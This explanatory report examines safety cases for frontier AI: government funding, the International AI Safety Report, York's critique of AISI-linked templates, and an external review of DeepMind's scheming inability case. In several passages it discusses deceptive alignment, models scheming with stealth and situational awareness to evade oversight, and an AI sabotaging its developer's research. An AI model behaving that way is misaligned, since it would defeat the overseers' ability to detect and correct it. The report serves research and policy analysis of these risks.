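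The AI Security Institute's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced* reports seed grants of up to £200,000 each, so the 20 grants total at most £4 million. One went to Adel Bibi, a machine-learning researcher at Oxford, for work on the safety of AI agents that operate computers, according to the Oxford Robotics Institute's *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience*.

A search found no AISI grant to York, Adelard, City St George's or SRI. The search didn't cover every award in this round or AISI's other grant schemes, so an assurance group may well have received one.

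The institute might also have appeared at SAINTS, York's doctoral centre, which is directed by Ibrahim Habli. UKRI (2023), the national research funder, summarised the centre's plan as training 60 researchers in the design and through-life assurance of autonomous systems that use AI. SAINTS is one of 12 centres that share £117 million from UKRI, an average of just under £10 million each.

The University of York lists the centre's partners by sector. The regulation group includes the Health and Safety Executive, the medicines regulator MHRA and the standards body BSI, and the research institutes group consists of two branches of Germany's Fraunhofer. AISI is in neither group, which suggests but doesn't prove that it is not a formal partner.

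On this evidence, assurance researchers reached frontier AI mainly through public bodies other than AISI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology was responsible for AISI, ARIA and UKRI, so separate ministries don't explain why. Public money may not have been the main source of funding. Lloyd's Register Foundation lists a grant of £13.9 million for York's centre and its work from 2017 to 2028, about thirty times the value of SAFER-ADS. The centre has since advertised for researchers on the safety of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build applications. The University of York asked for people who could advance safety science "rather than simply applying existing techniques", but didn't say who would fund the posts.

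The funder also affected what researchers studied. ARIA paid for a study of cars and ONR for one of nuclear sites, so the researchers could ask what a model would do in a known setting. AISI wanted to know whether a developer could safely release a model to people it would never meet, but no known public grant or contract paid an assurance group to work on that question.

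## International reports and institutes outside Britain

Assurance researchers have also contributed to government work on frontier AI by commenting on drafts. The best-documented case is John McDermid, director of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy. He reviewed a British government paper in 2023 and has since advised on three editions of the International AI Safety Report.

### McDermid's part

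The British government published *Frontier AI*, a paper on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, on 25 October 2023, a week before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. McDermid was one of eight reviewers. The others included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of machine learning, and Paul Christiano, who later joined the US AI Safety Institute. The government thanked the reviewers for their "insightful comments" but added that they "only provided comments for consideration" and that the paper did not represent their views.

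The summit led to the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. McDermid was a Senior Adviser to the interim edition of May 2024 and the full editions of January 2025 and February 2026. The 2026 edition lists 24 Senior Advisers and describes their role (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). Subject specialists comment on early drafts, then Senior Advisers, government nominees, companies and civil society groups review a combined draft. The writers consider all the comments and use those they think appropriate, and Bengio has final responsibility. McDermid could therefore object to a passage but not block it, and the published account doesn't link any change to a particular adviser.

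The work also connects McDermid with AISI, which supplied nine members of the 2026 report's secretariat. The secretariat supports the project, but the independent writing team decides what goes into the report.

McDermid also followed AISI's work on safety frameworks. In *CfAA Director responds to review of AI safety practices*, published on York's website in late 2024, he mentioned the presentations at AISI's November conference. He may have attended, although he could also have learned about them afterwards.

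### Safety cases in the International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report has described safety cases in each edition and in an update between editions. Its assessment became more guarded as developers began to use the term.

| Publication | Account of safety cases | Reservations |
|---|---|---|
| Interim edition, May 2024 | The developer must show that its product stays within a regulator's limit on risk | Safety cases often leave out important risks, and the reviewer needs technical expertise |
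| First full edition, January 2025 | Much the same, with an inability argument as an example | Safety cases may leave out important risks, and the reviewer needs expertise and other resources |
| Update, November 2025 | An emerging method, adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear engineering | Few developers use it, and experts dispute whether it suits general-purpose AI |
| Second full edition, February 2026 | A structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a particular context | Not every method in the list will suit every developer |

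The first two accounts are right that the developer carries the burden of proof, but they leave out ALARP, which can require a British company to reduce a risk further even after it has met the regulator's limit.

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) gave a practical reason to use safety cases when nobody knows how fast AI will improve. A weak model can do less harm, so its developer should be able to show more easily that it is safe. The work required would then rise with the model's abilities, however fast they improved.

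The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) listed safety cases among the ways to reduce risk, alongside staged releases. The 2026 edition lists them instead among methods for analysing and evaluating risk. This classification is better, because an argument that a system is safe doesn't make it safer, though writing one can show developers that they need better safeguards.

The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* suggested that AMLAS, York's method for building safety assurance into the development of machine-learning components, might be useful for general-purpose AI. The November 2025 update cited *The BIG Argument*, a York paper on AI safety cases that McDermid co-wrote, along with AISI's work and the 2024 papers led by Clymer and Buhl. None of this shows that McDermid proposed the references to York.

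### Where the report agrees with safety engineers

The January 2025 edition criticises AI companies for mostly testing a model after they have built it and then turning the results into estimates of risk. Many assurance researchers would share this criticism. Safety engineers start earlier, by working out how accidents could happen while they can still change the design. The methods the edition mentions include the hazard and operability study, in which a team goes through a design asking what would happen if, for example, a pipe carried too much liquid or none. The writers said researchers had begun to adapt hazard analysis and safety cases to AI, but that the work was at an early stage.

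The report also discusses who decides how much risk is acceptable. The interim edition gave the example of nuclear operators, who must keep the estimated chance of a radioactive release beyond the plant below one in a million. It described it as an advantage that a publicly accountable body sets this limit openly. Frontier AI developers still largely decide for themselves. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2026 that there was no established way to check a developer's decision to accept a risk before the model was released. For a North Sea platform, the regulator makes that check when it reviews the operator's safety case.

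Publishing more documents would not fill the gap. The November update described a study by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development of 20 organisations that had reported on how they manage AI risk. Most combined measurements with expert judgement, but few published their full methods or systematically checked whether the controls they described worked in practice. A company that wrote its safety case in the same way could easily end up with what Haddon-Cave called "paper safety".

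Practice on defence in depth seems to have moved towards the engineers' advice. Bloomfield and Rushby complained in December 2024 that none of the frameworks they had examined mentioned it. The January 2025 edition described one company's promise to build several layers of defence against the misuse of its models, and in 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that multiple frameworks referred to defence in depth. On this evidence, the change can't be credited to Bloomfield and Rushby's conference paper, because the interim report had recommended layered defences seven months before they finished it.

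### A system safety critic becomes a reviewer

Roel Dobbe, a Dutch researcher in system safety, published *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) in response to the first full edition. System safety is the branch of safety engineering that looks for the causes of accidents in how people, organisations and equipment interact. Dobbe credited the report with recognising that companies know more about their systems than governments do, and that competition leads them to give safety lower priority. As the title suggests, Dobbe thought the field as a whole still treated safety too much as a technical property of models.

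Bengio and colleagues name Dobbe, who had criticised the work from a safety engineering perspective, as an informal reviewer of the 2026 edition.

The 2026 edition describes system safety more fully in its list of methods. The 2025 entry, "safety analysis", was mainly about how the failure of one component could endanger the whole system. The new entry, "system safety analysis", adds human factors, the system's surroundings and interactions between subsystems, and names systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method from system safety. The change is in the direction Dobbe wanted, but the writers may have made it without his advice, because the main text of the 2025 edition had already said that accidents can have more complex causes than component failure.

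In STPA, engineers draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of a system, and then ask how each command could cause harm. Suppose an AI company can take a model offline when criminals start using it for a new kind of cyberattack. The command could go wrong in four ways:

- Staff don't withdraw the model when they should.
- They withdraw it while a hospital is relying on it.
- They withdraw it too late.
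- They put it back online too soon.

The engineers then look for reasons why each might happen. For example, the monitoring team might see the attack but need permission from an executive who is asleep in another time zone. An analysis of component failures could miss this problem, because every component is working as designed. The engineers' method would suit the monitoring branch of AISI's cyber template, since that branch depends on people noticing an attack and acting in time.

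### Two meanings of "risk case"

The interim and January 2025 editions both suggest reviewing a safety case alongside a "risk case" produced by a red team of outside experts, because the safety case may leave out important risks. At York, Feakins and colleagues trace this idea to the 2024 paper by Joshua Clymer and three co-authors. They object that the paper covered it in little detail, that authorities such as the Ministry of Defence had reviewed and rejected risk cases, and that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, not to accompany them.

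The history begins in 2009, when Haddon-Cave's inquiry into the Nimrod accident recommended a single, concise, through-life "Risk Case" for each type of military aircraft. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, a consultancy's summary of the inquiry, explains that the new name was meant to remind people that they were managing risk and should not assume safety. A risk case would give "reasonable confirmation" that risks were as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

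The Military Aviation Authority (2014), the regulator that the ministry created after the inquiry, said in a presentation that the government had accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations. Renaming safety cases was one of the four it rejected.

But the ministry accepted much of what Haddon-Cave wanted the new name to stand for. The MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations* records what happened to each proposal. In 2009 the defence secretary promised rules and guidance on "platform risk cases". The regulator issued them two years later as rules on safety cases, and the auditors marked the recommendation as completed. Haddon-Cave had also wanted the regulator to own each risk case. The defence secretary agreed in principle, but the armed services managed the cases and the regulator audited them.

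The regulator also agreed with Haddon-Cave's diagnosis, complaining in a 2014 presentation that a "Safety Case industry" had produced paper safety at the expense of real safety. Under the new arrangements, a senior officer had to declare personally that every risk to life from an aircraft was at least tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), and flying would stop if the officer withdrew the declaration. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* still uses the term "safety case".

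The risk case in the International AI Safety Report differs from the one Haddon-Cave proposed. His would have replaced the safety case, and the people in charge of the aircraft would have produced it to show that they had the risks under control. In the AI version, outsiders would argue that the system could be dangerous, in a document that accompanies the developer's safety case. Nothing in the defence records suggests that the ministry considered a second, opposing document, so its decision is not evidence against one. Feakins and colleagues are right about the history, including the original purpose of risk cases, but that history concerns Haddon-Cave's proposal.

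Assurance research offers some support for the AI version, because the counter-cases that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend in Assurance 2.0 have much the same purpose.

The complaint about detail is stronger, and it applies to the International AI Safety Report as well. The report gives the idea one sentence in each of its two editions, without explaining what access the red team would have, who would pay it, or what should happen if both documents were convincing. These details matter. For example, an outside team might notice that a kettle's safety case ignores the risk of a child pulling on the cord, but a team given only the makers' list of hazards, and no kettle to examine, could easily miss it too.

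McDermid was a Senior Adviser to both editions, but no public record shows whether he commented on the sentence. The 2026 edition's entry on safety cases omits the suggestion.

### The Singapore Consensus

The Singapore Consensus is a list of research priorities that AI companies, academics and government bodies drew up after a meeting in Singapore in April 2025. According to Feakins and colleagues, both this document and the International AI Safety Report define safety cases by referring to the 2024 papers led by Clymer and Buhl. Buhl and colleagues had taken their definition from Britain's Ministry of Defence, so the Singapore Consensus draws on it indirectly.

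Agnès Delaborde, who works on AI evaluation at LNE, France's national metrology and testing laboratory, co-wrote the 2025 document. None of York's leading assurance researchers, such as McDermid and Habli, co-wrote it, and neither did Bloomfield or Rushby.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann et al., 2026) is the second version and followed another meeting in May 2026. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to it. It uses a good deal of safety engineering vocabulary. The part on risk assessment has a section on "system safety assessment", and the part on building AI systems goes from specification and validation through design to verification, much as Bloomfield and Rushby's eight steps do. A companion report on AI agents includes "runtime assurance" and "interruptibility" among its ten principles.

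The writers also made societal resilience a separate area of research, because a growing number of incidents had shown that preventing harm was not enough. In 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby had asked for more attention to recovery, though nothing links their paper to the change.

The 2026 list of contributors includes staff of the British, Japanese and Korean institutes and the European Union's AI Office, but nobody from York or LNE. Testing and verification specialists also contributed. Sebastian Hallensleben works at Resaro, which tests AI products. Djordje Žikelić of Singapore Management University, who contributed to both versions, studies how to prove mathematically that a system meets its specification. Their work can supply evidence for a safety case, but neither is known mainly for research on safety cases.

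### France, the United States and Japan

Delaborde's laboratory, LNE, is a member of the French institute, INESIA. The French government announced INESIA in January 2025 as a partnership of existing bodies, without creating a new legal entity. The other members are the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria and PEReN, a government office that analyses digital platforms. LNE tests products such as medical devices, so INESIA's design includes people with experience of safety-critical products.

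Testing is only part of assurance, and INESIA's structure doesn't show that anyone there is responsible for using test results to argue that a frontier model is safe in use. The 2025 Singapore Consensus is a joint product to which an LNE specialist contributed, but she was one of many authors and it is not an INESIA document.

The US institute, renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government body with long experience of measurement and technical standards. Its main channel for outside advice was a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and other organisations, which NIST launched in February 2024 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium. The institute could consult safety-critical specialists through it, but members joined as organisations, so the membership list doesn't show whether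 any safety engineers took part.

The US institute has no known joint safety case or paper with an assurance research group. Its best-known joint work is a technical report with AISI on their tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in 2024. The contributors to the 2026 Singapore Consensus include no one from the US institute, though its former chief technology officer, Elham Tabassi, took part as a member of the Brookings Institution, a think tank.

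Japan set up its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body that works on software and cybersecurity. The agency had published introductory guides to STPA since 2016, so it was familiar with safety engineering before the institute existed. That doesn't show that the people behind the guides work on frontier AI or advise those who do. The institute's joint work includes a comparison of Japanese and American guidance on AI risk, published with NIST in 2024. Yuma Kurihara represented the institute among the contributors to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, but there is no known joint work between the institute and an assurance group on a frontier AI safety case.

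## York researchers' critique of the institute's safety cases

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (March 2026), Feakins and two colleagues at the University of York argue that AISI, its partners and several AI companies have adopted the safety case but left out much of its method. They say this work has been very influential and has helped people think about the risks of releasing a model, but they think it has gone in the wrong direction.

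Shaun Feakins and Ibrahim Habli work at SAINTS, York's doctoral centre for safe AI, and Phillip Morgan also belongs to York Law School. On 15 July 2026 Feakins and colleagues published a shorter version in the conference proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. In both versions, they call for more collaboration between assurance researchers and frontier AI specialists. The acknowledgements list only the funder, so there is no sign that anyone at AISI commented on a draft.

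### What they surveyed

The March version has an appendix listing 13 documents, of which eleven are papers or sketches and two are the safety frameworks of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The authors looked for work on safety cases from AISI, Apollo Research, Redwood Research and frontier AI companies, and for work cited in the International AI Safety Report. They call the list illustrative and don't describe a search or say what they left out. They note that none of the research had gone through formal peer review, probably because the field moves fast.

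The appendix lists AISI as a source of five of the 13 documents. It credits the cyber template to the Centre for the Governance of AI, but AISI staff co-wrote it, so the institute contributed to at least six. The critique therefore addresses a whole field, which the authors call "alignment safety cases", and AISI is that field's largest single contributor.

A list like this is good enough for finding examples of a fault but not for showing how common it is. The York researchers say that "many" alignment safety cases ignore a model's development or cover it only briefly, and they cite four. They don't record which of the 13 do this.

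### Whether the recommendation loses its ground

Feakins and colleagues set out their central argument in four steps, which in plainer words are:

1. Engineers have used safety cases in safety-critical industries.
2. Those industries have techniques that would also be useful for frontier AI.
3. AI developers should therefore use safety cases.
4. If developers don't carry over any of the relevant techniques, step 2 gives them no reason to accept step 3.

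Suppose a hospital adopts checklists because they have worked well for pilots, but its surgeons fill them in after the operation. The hospital can no longer cite aviation's safety record as support, because pilots complete theirs before take-off. The checklists might still help, for example by revealing a missing swab, but the hospital would need its own evidence for that.

The reasoning is valid, but the fourth step is inaccurate. The researchers themselves report that every document they surveyed draws on safety-critical methods or literature in some form. For instance, the cyber template uses CAE, and the debate sketch records defeaters. The researchers need a weaker version of the step, which is that the more AI developers leave out of what made safety cases work, the less the record of older industries counts.

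This weaker version is plausible, but applying it requires knowing which techniques were effective, and nobody has good evidence about that. Habli, who also co-wrote the critique, concedes with Hawkins and other colleagues in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) that industries adopt the method on "face validity rather than conclusive evidence". If nobody has measured how well the whole method works, it is hard to say how much dropping one part would weaken it.

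Buhl and colleagues mention older industries in their opening pages, but most of their reasons for the recommendation concern AI itself. Frontier models are so new and varied that a regulator would struggle to write good rules for them. Developers know more about their models than officials do, and the few companies that build such models can afford the paperwork. Writing an argument down also exposes its gaps and makes it easier to see what follows if a safeguard stops working. Someone could accept these reasons without relying on a comparison with aviation, although Buhl and colleagues cite studies from other industries for some of these benefits.

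Under the York argument, therefore, companies still have reason to write safety cases, but they can't cite aviation's record to support one written in a quite different way. The York researchers come close to saying this when they suggest that the idea should be "rephrased", presumably meaning renamed, if developers only present evidence at release.

### Release decisions and the rest of a model's life

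Feakins and colleagues' main criticism is that frontier AI researchers neglect the through-life principle. They say AI researchers mostly use safety cases to justify releasing a model that already exists, on the grounds that its developer can't find anything wrong with it. In aviation, by contrast, they say an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". Manufacturers do run tests, such as checking what a bird strike does to a propeller, but testing is only one of many steps.

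Timing matters because a developer has fewer options once a model exists. Suppose a company learns a week before release that its model can explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen. It can add a filter, restrict access or cancel the release. If it had considered this hazard before training, it could also have removed the relevant papers from the training data. The York researchers give filtering training data as one example of a through-life measure. Another is for managers to consider, before anyone builds a new type of model, whether better performance is worth losing the ability to follow the model's reasoning.

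The York researchers find the release-only approach most clearly in the March 2024 paper by Joshua Clymer and three co-authors. That paper concerns a fixed "deployment window", and its stated focus is deployment decisions. Clymer and colleagues add that developers could adapt the framework to decide whether to continue training, but the York researchers object that this treats training and release as separate questions when each depends on the other.

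The charge fits some of the other work less well. Buhl and colleagues chose deployment as their "primary example" but said that safety cases might also inform decisions such as whether to begin a training run. They describe a development team using the safety case throughout a system's life to judge how safe the system is and what safeguards it still needs. In a February 2025 AISI blog post, Buhl and colleagues also describe an evolving case that engineers consult during development. The debate sketch is a stronger counterexample because its whole argument depends on how the developer trains the system and continues training it after release.

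The York researchers acknowledge that Buhl and colleagues briefly discuss through-life steps and that Hilton and colleagues, in AISI's paper on method, mention development but leave it "relatively unexplored". The two sides therefore disagree more about emphasis than principle. The criticism is fairest for inability arguments such as the cyber template, which do not depend on how the developer built the model.

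The York authors also read Hilton and colleagues as implying that a company's safety culture matters only in arguments about less capable systems. They think it matters more as systems become more capable, and they are surely right. A good culture can't make a very dangerous model safe by itself, but staff who ignore a warning about such a model can do more harm.

There are still good reasons to start with release. Release is a clear decision that managers or a regulator can refuse to approve. Developers already test finished models under their safety frameworks, so, as Buhl and colleagues point out, a first safety case could use arguments that are implicit in those frameworks. And a developer often learns what a model can do only after training it, which makes hazard analysis at the design stage partly guesswork. An aircraft designer can calculate the effect of thickening a wing spar, but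 an AI developer usually has to train the model to find out what a change in the training data does.

But a model can do harm before its public release. The system in AISI's own debate sketch works inside an AI company and might sabotage the company's research, so a safety case that begins with public release would come too late to address that hazard.

The York authors think the narrow approach has already misled other researchers. They cite a 2025 paper in which Dillon Bowen and three co-authors say that, under the Ministry of Defence's rules, evaluators need only confirm "a single compelling safety case" before testing can stop. This is wrong because the ministry requires a through-life case. The York authors are guessing that Bowen and his co-authors got the idea from AI safety papers, and call this only "feasible".

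### Smaller complaints

Feakins and colleagues also criticise Clymer and his co-authors for suggesting that safety case arguments could become hard standards, because safety cases are meant to adapt to their context. Yet they recommend standards for frontier AI modelled on the car industry's safety integrity levels, which specify how much a safety measure has to reduce a risk. The two positions are compatible if a standard sets the target and leaves the method open, but the paper doesn't explain when a helpful standard becomes a rigid one.

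The York researchers also say the idea of a "national security safety case" would surprise safety engineers, who have traditionally treated safety and security as separate subjects. One of the two hazards in their own example is dangerous information about weapons reaching malicious users, which is at least partly a security problem.

The York researchers are more persuasive about the definition of a hazard. Clymer and his co-authors limited their framework to catastrophes, meaning billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. The York researchers ask whether a fault such as learning the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when someone can foresee enough deaths. In safety engineering it does not, because the size of the harm affects the risk, not whether there is a hazard. A developer who considers only catastrophes may overlook a fault that causes small harms today and large ones in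 a more capable model. The York researchers give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, which could amplify bias or harm people psychologically.

### The safety case York drew instead

The paper ends with a basic example in GSN, intended to be built on later. The proceedings version by Feakins and colleagues has the full diagram. The top goal is that a frontier AI system "does not lead to" catastrophic impact in its operational context. The developer fills in the details of that context, which could be a public service or part of critical transport infrastructure.

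The first strategy is to argue about each hazardous event in a list, two of which the example develops. One is deceptive alignment, a form of scheming in which a model behaves well in training while hiding different goals. The other is a model giving users dangerous chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) information. For each event, the next strategy is to argue that the developer has sufficient controls during development, at deployment and afterwards.

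The controls on deceptive alignment include training the model so that its written reasoning reflects more faithfully how it reached its answer. The developer also examines the model's internal workings for signs that it can detect when it is being tested, and monitors for unfaithful reasoning after release. The paper suggests debate as one training method, citing AISI's sketch. The table shows the CBRN branch, where X stands for an unspecified number.

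| Claim about a control | Evidence offered for it |
|---|---|
| Steps taken before training limit the model's ability to produce CBRN content | Filtering the training data cut harmful output by X% compared with earlier models |
| Later training limits the output of what the model did learn | Training on human feedback cut such output by X%, and another technique makes some jailbreaks harder |
| Written rules for the model and automated oversight limit the output | Red-teamers worked for more than X hours before they found a jailbreak |
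| Monitoring after release detects CBRN content | Monitoring identifies weaknesses at a "control rate" of X% |
| Identity checks limit malicious users' access | Unverified users get restricted access, and only identified organisations or researchers can train the model further |

The York researchers' example follows their own main recommendation, because it includes decisions made before the model existed. But it stops at "post-deployment" and has no stage for retiring the model, although they say a safety case should continue through to decommissioning.

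It does less well on explanation. Every item of evidence in the diagram is attached directly to a claim, which the York researchers had criticised in C2.2 of AISI's cyber template. This does little harm here, because the claims mostly restate the measurements. The more serious gap is one level higher, between measurements showing that a control *limits* dangerous output and the goal that the controls are *sufficient*. The diagram's only three strategies are all above this point, so it doesn't explain why limiting dangerous output to the measured extent is sufficient.

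Filling in the blanks shows why this matters. Suppose users make a million dangerous requests a year. Filtering the training data leaves the model able to answer half of them, later training stops 90% of those answers, and monitoring blocks 95% of the rest:

1,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 2,500

Although each control looks impressive, 2,500 dangerous answers still get through. The calculation optimistically assumes that the controls fail independently. Whether 2,500 is acceptable depends on how dangerous the answers are and how much risk society will tolerate. The diagram includes no limit to compare the number with, although the authors say elsewhere in the paper that regulators, users and developers must decide how much remaining risk to accept.

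A worked example in the March version has a similar gap. Feakins and colleagues begin by noting that developers can't remove all CBRN information from their enormous training datasets. The developer therefore trains the model on human feedback, then adds "deliberative alignment", in which the model learns written safety rules and reasons about them before it answers. Finally, the person responsible for the risk decides whether to accept what remains. In the example, this person accepts greater sycophancy, a side effect of training on human feedback. A careful engineer would record that risk too, but the example omits the CBRN risk that remains after both measures, which most needs someone to take responsibility for it.

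The example is also as narrow as the work the authors criticise. Its top goal concerns catastrophe, and both of its hazards come from the AI safety literature. The authors follow good practice by marking the completeness of the hazard list as needing a separate argument about confidence, but they don't supply that argument.

None of this would be a serious fault in a first template, and AISI's cyber template was also a proof of concept with known gaps. Three researchers from a leading centre of safety case research ran into the same difficulty as AISI, which is that nobody yet knows how to get from a test result on a language model to a claim that the risk is acceptable. This suggests that the explanations are not missing simply because AI researchers don't know the method.

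### Whether safety cases distort thinking

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raises a different objection in Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*. Greenblatt thinks that asking researchers to write a safety case makes them argue that a model is safe, which is bad for their judgement. Commercial pressure makes this worse. Greenblatt expects that a company that couldn't write a good safety case would very likely carry on anyway, so its staff would be under pressure to make a weak one look convincing.

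Greenblatt would prefer companies to publish risk reports that gather the important evidence about current and near-future catastrophic risk at the company. A report would cover whether the company had kept its commitments, what had gone wrong, what employees thought of the risks, and which dangers nobody had enough evidence to rule out. It wouldn't have to reach a conclusion about the level of risk. Outside experts with no financial stake in the company would review the report and say publicly whether the company had cut anything important from the published version.

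An obvious objection, which Greenblatt's post discusses, is that this takes the burden of proof off developers. Evidence about advanced AI is likely to be thin, and companies can avoid looking for bad news. With thin evidence, a company would have to stop if it had to prove safety, but could go ahead if critics had to prove danger. Greenblatt agrees that the burden should fall on developers, but doubts that anyone would take strong action just because a safety case was poor. An emphasis on safety cases might also make employees less likely to look for signs of danger. One reader commented that renaming the document wouldn't make its authors much more willing to write about extreme dangers.

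Feakins and colleagues think Greenblatt's criticism unintentionally supports their position. In their view, Greenblatt is really describing "paper safety", and the remedy is to collect evidence about risk throughout development, as a proper safety case requires. They summarise Greenblatt as saying that safety cases aren't useful, but the post is milder than that. Greenblatt writes that developers should plausibly try to write safety cases and include them in the risk report for reviewers to criticise, but objects to making them the main thing that companies disclose.

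Their reply addresses the evidence but not the team's motive, since a team can collect evidence for years and still set out to show that its product is safe. Haddon-Cave made this complaint about the Nimrod safety case. Assurance researchers' other remedies for bias, including defeaters, counter-cases and independent review, answer Greenblatt's objection better than starting earlier does.

Greenblatt's argument also depends heavily on the assumption that a company would proceed without a good safety case. The operator of a North Sea oil platform couldn't, because the regulator has to accept the case before work starts. When a regulator can reject a weak case, the people writing it have a reason to find its flaws first. The York researchers call the rules and institutions around safety cases an important subject for future research. Without such rules and institutions, even a thorough through-life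 case could suffer from the pressure Greenblatt describes.

Researchers who have worked on safety cases for AI also disagree about how much more effort to spend on them. Clymer still values them, mainly because writing one clarifies a researcher's thinking. Doing so drew Clymer's attention, for example, to faults too rare to appear in tests but common enough to appear in use. But Clymer prefers risk reports for the near future, since safety cases take more work and set stricter conditions on development, which makes them harder to win political support for. Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote AISI's sketch on AI control, thinks the field spends too much time on situations in which companies or governments would accept costly safety measures. Another researcher takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that developers want to release systems that may be unsafe, so somebody should require them to make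 the case that the systems are safe enough.

This disagreement is awkward for York's proposal because a through-life safety case takes more work than one written for release, and some of the people who would have to write it already think the less demanding version isn't worth publishing. Practice may be moving toward Greenblatt's position, since the third version of Anthropic's safety framework provides for risk reports. If a company updated such a report throughout a model's development and invited outsiders to challenge it, the result would be much like what York wants, except that nobody would have to conclude that the model was safe.

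### York's alternative and the response

York researchers had published their own approach, called BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded), a year before the critique. Habli and colleagues distinguish "upstream" safety, which concerns what a model can do wherever people use it, from "downstream" safety, which concerns a particular system in a particular setting, and they want one safety case to cover both. The top level of the case is an ethical argument that the benefits, risks and limits on people's freedom are fairly shared. The next level is an argument about the whole system in its setting, such as a passenger ferry and its crew. The lowest level concerns the AI models, with one type of argument for models trained for a single purpose and another for general-purpose models. In one example, a satellite that looks for wildfires must detect 95% of the active fires it passes over, because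 missing a fire is a hazard. The argument for general-purpose models is less developed, and here Habli and colleagues point to early templates and sketches from frontier AI researchers. They call that work "significant and essential", a more favourable judgment than the one Habli co-signed in 2026. They also present their approach as building on AISI's view that safety cases should cover more than the technical system.

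Searches for the critique's title and subject found no reply from AISI or from the former staff whose papers it discusses. Nobody searched specifically for replies, so a short or informal one may exist.

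## An outside review of Google DeepMind's scheming safety case

In April 2026, a month after the York researchers criticised the field as a whole, Robin Bloomfield and six co-authors published a detailed review of a single safety case, in which Google DeepMind had argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model was not capable of causing severe harm by scheming. They concluded in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala et al., 2026) that the published evidence doesn't support so strong a claim. Stephen Barrett had also led the 2025 attempt to measure confidence in AISI's cyber template. Bloomfield, who had only reviewed that paper, co-wrote this one with people who work on AI governance. None of the seven listed a government affiliation.

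### What DeepMind argued

Mary Phuong and eight co-authors set out the safety case in May 2025, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. It depends on two abilities. Stealth is the ability to get round oversight without anyone noticing. Situational awareness is the ability to discover and use relevant facts about one's own situation, such as which actions someone is monitoring. The argument has three steps:

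1. To cause severe harm in this deployment, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a top human and at least basic situational awareness.
2. The model lacks at least one of the two.
3. The model therefore could not cause severe harm, even if it was misaligned.

DeepMind based the stealth part of the first step on a comparison with employees. It reasoned that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company, so a model under similar oversight would need to be just as skilled. For the second step, DeepMind ran five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. The stealth tests included concealing an action and influencing a decision. In the awareness tests, the model had to notice something about its own situation to finish a task on a computer. Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly enough on both sets for DeepMind to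 describe it as "almost certainly incapable".

This approach avoids the harder problem of proving that a model's goals are good. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) had already outlined how a developer might argue that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by scheming. Its co-authors included Tomek Korbak of AISI and David Lindner, who later co-wrote DeepMind's safety case.

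### Six reviewers, one day a week

The review very likely grew out of "Stress-testing a loss of control safety case", a volunteer project that Arcadia Impact (2026) advertised in January. Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce wanted experienced professionals who could give eight hours a week for twelve weeks. The project's expert guide was Henry Papadatos, executive director of the non-profit SaferAI and later a co-author of the review.

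Six people each spent about one day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months in all. Between them they knew about system safety, AI governance, machine learning and AI model testing, but some had never worked on a safety case before. They relied on public documents: DeepMind's paper, its safety framework and the model card (a short description published with the model). Phuong clarified the intended top claim before they started, and they gave DeepMind a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

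The team first studied CAE and Assurance 2.0. Each member then read DeepMind's paper alone and wrote down doubts, to avoid being swayed by the others' first impressions. The team spent the next six weeks on a structured review, starting with the scope of the safety case and the decision it supported. Two members each took one branch of the argument, looked for defeaters at every step, and then criticised each other's work. Meanwhile, the team drew a model of the system, traced routes by which it could cause harm, searched for counterexamples, read the studies DeepMind had cited, and assessed the test results. Finally, it wrote three counter-cases against DeepMind's reliance on tests, on human oversight, and on evidence about the model but not the company.

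The reviewers credit this structure with revealing important problems. But they also report that they had already listed many of the problems after the first reading, and that the members with the most relevant experience found them most easily. The reviewers had studied the method the week before, and no second team reviewed the case without it, so it is hard to separate the method's contribution from the reviewers' expertise.

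### Objections to the claim and its scope

The appendix lists 20 defeaters and marks ten as already noted by DeepMind. Five of those ten concern human oversight and five concern the tests. Of the ten new ones, six challenge the top claim or the idea that severe harm requires both abilities.

The reviewers held DeepMind's safety case to the standard for one that supports a decision to deploy a model. This may have been too demanding, because they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case that way or meant it as research. The Gemini 2.5 Pro model card cites the case, which suggests a practical use, but DeepMind's framework at the time described its approach to misalignment as exploratory.

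The top claim in DeepMind's diagram is broader than the argument for it. It covers any severe harm from a misaligned model, but the paper is mostly about harm through scheming. The reviewers understood that DeepMind had chosen the broad wording on purpose because it assumed human oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. They recommended either narrowing the claim or adding arguments about other ways a model could do harm.

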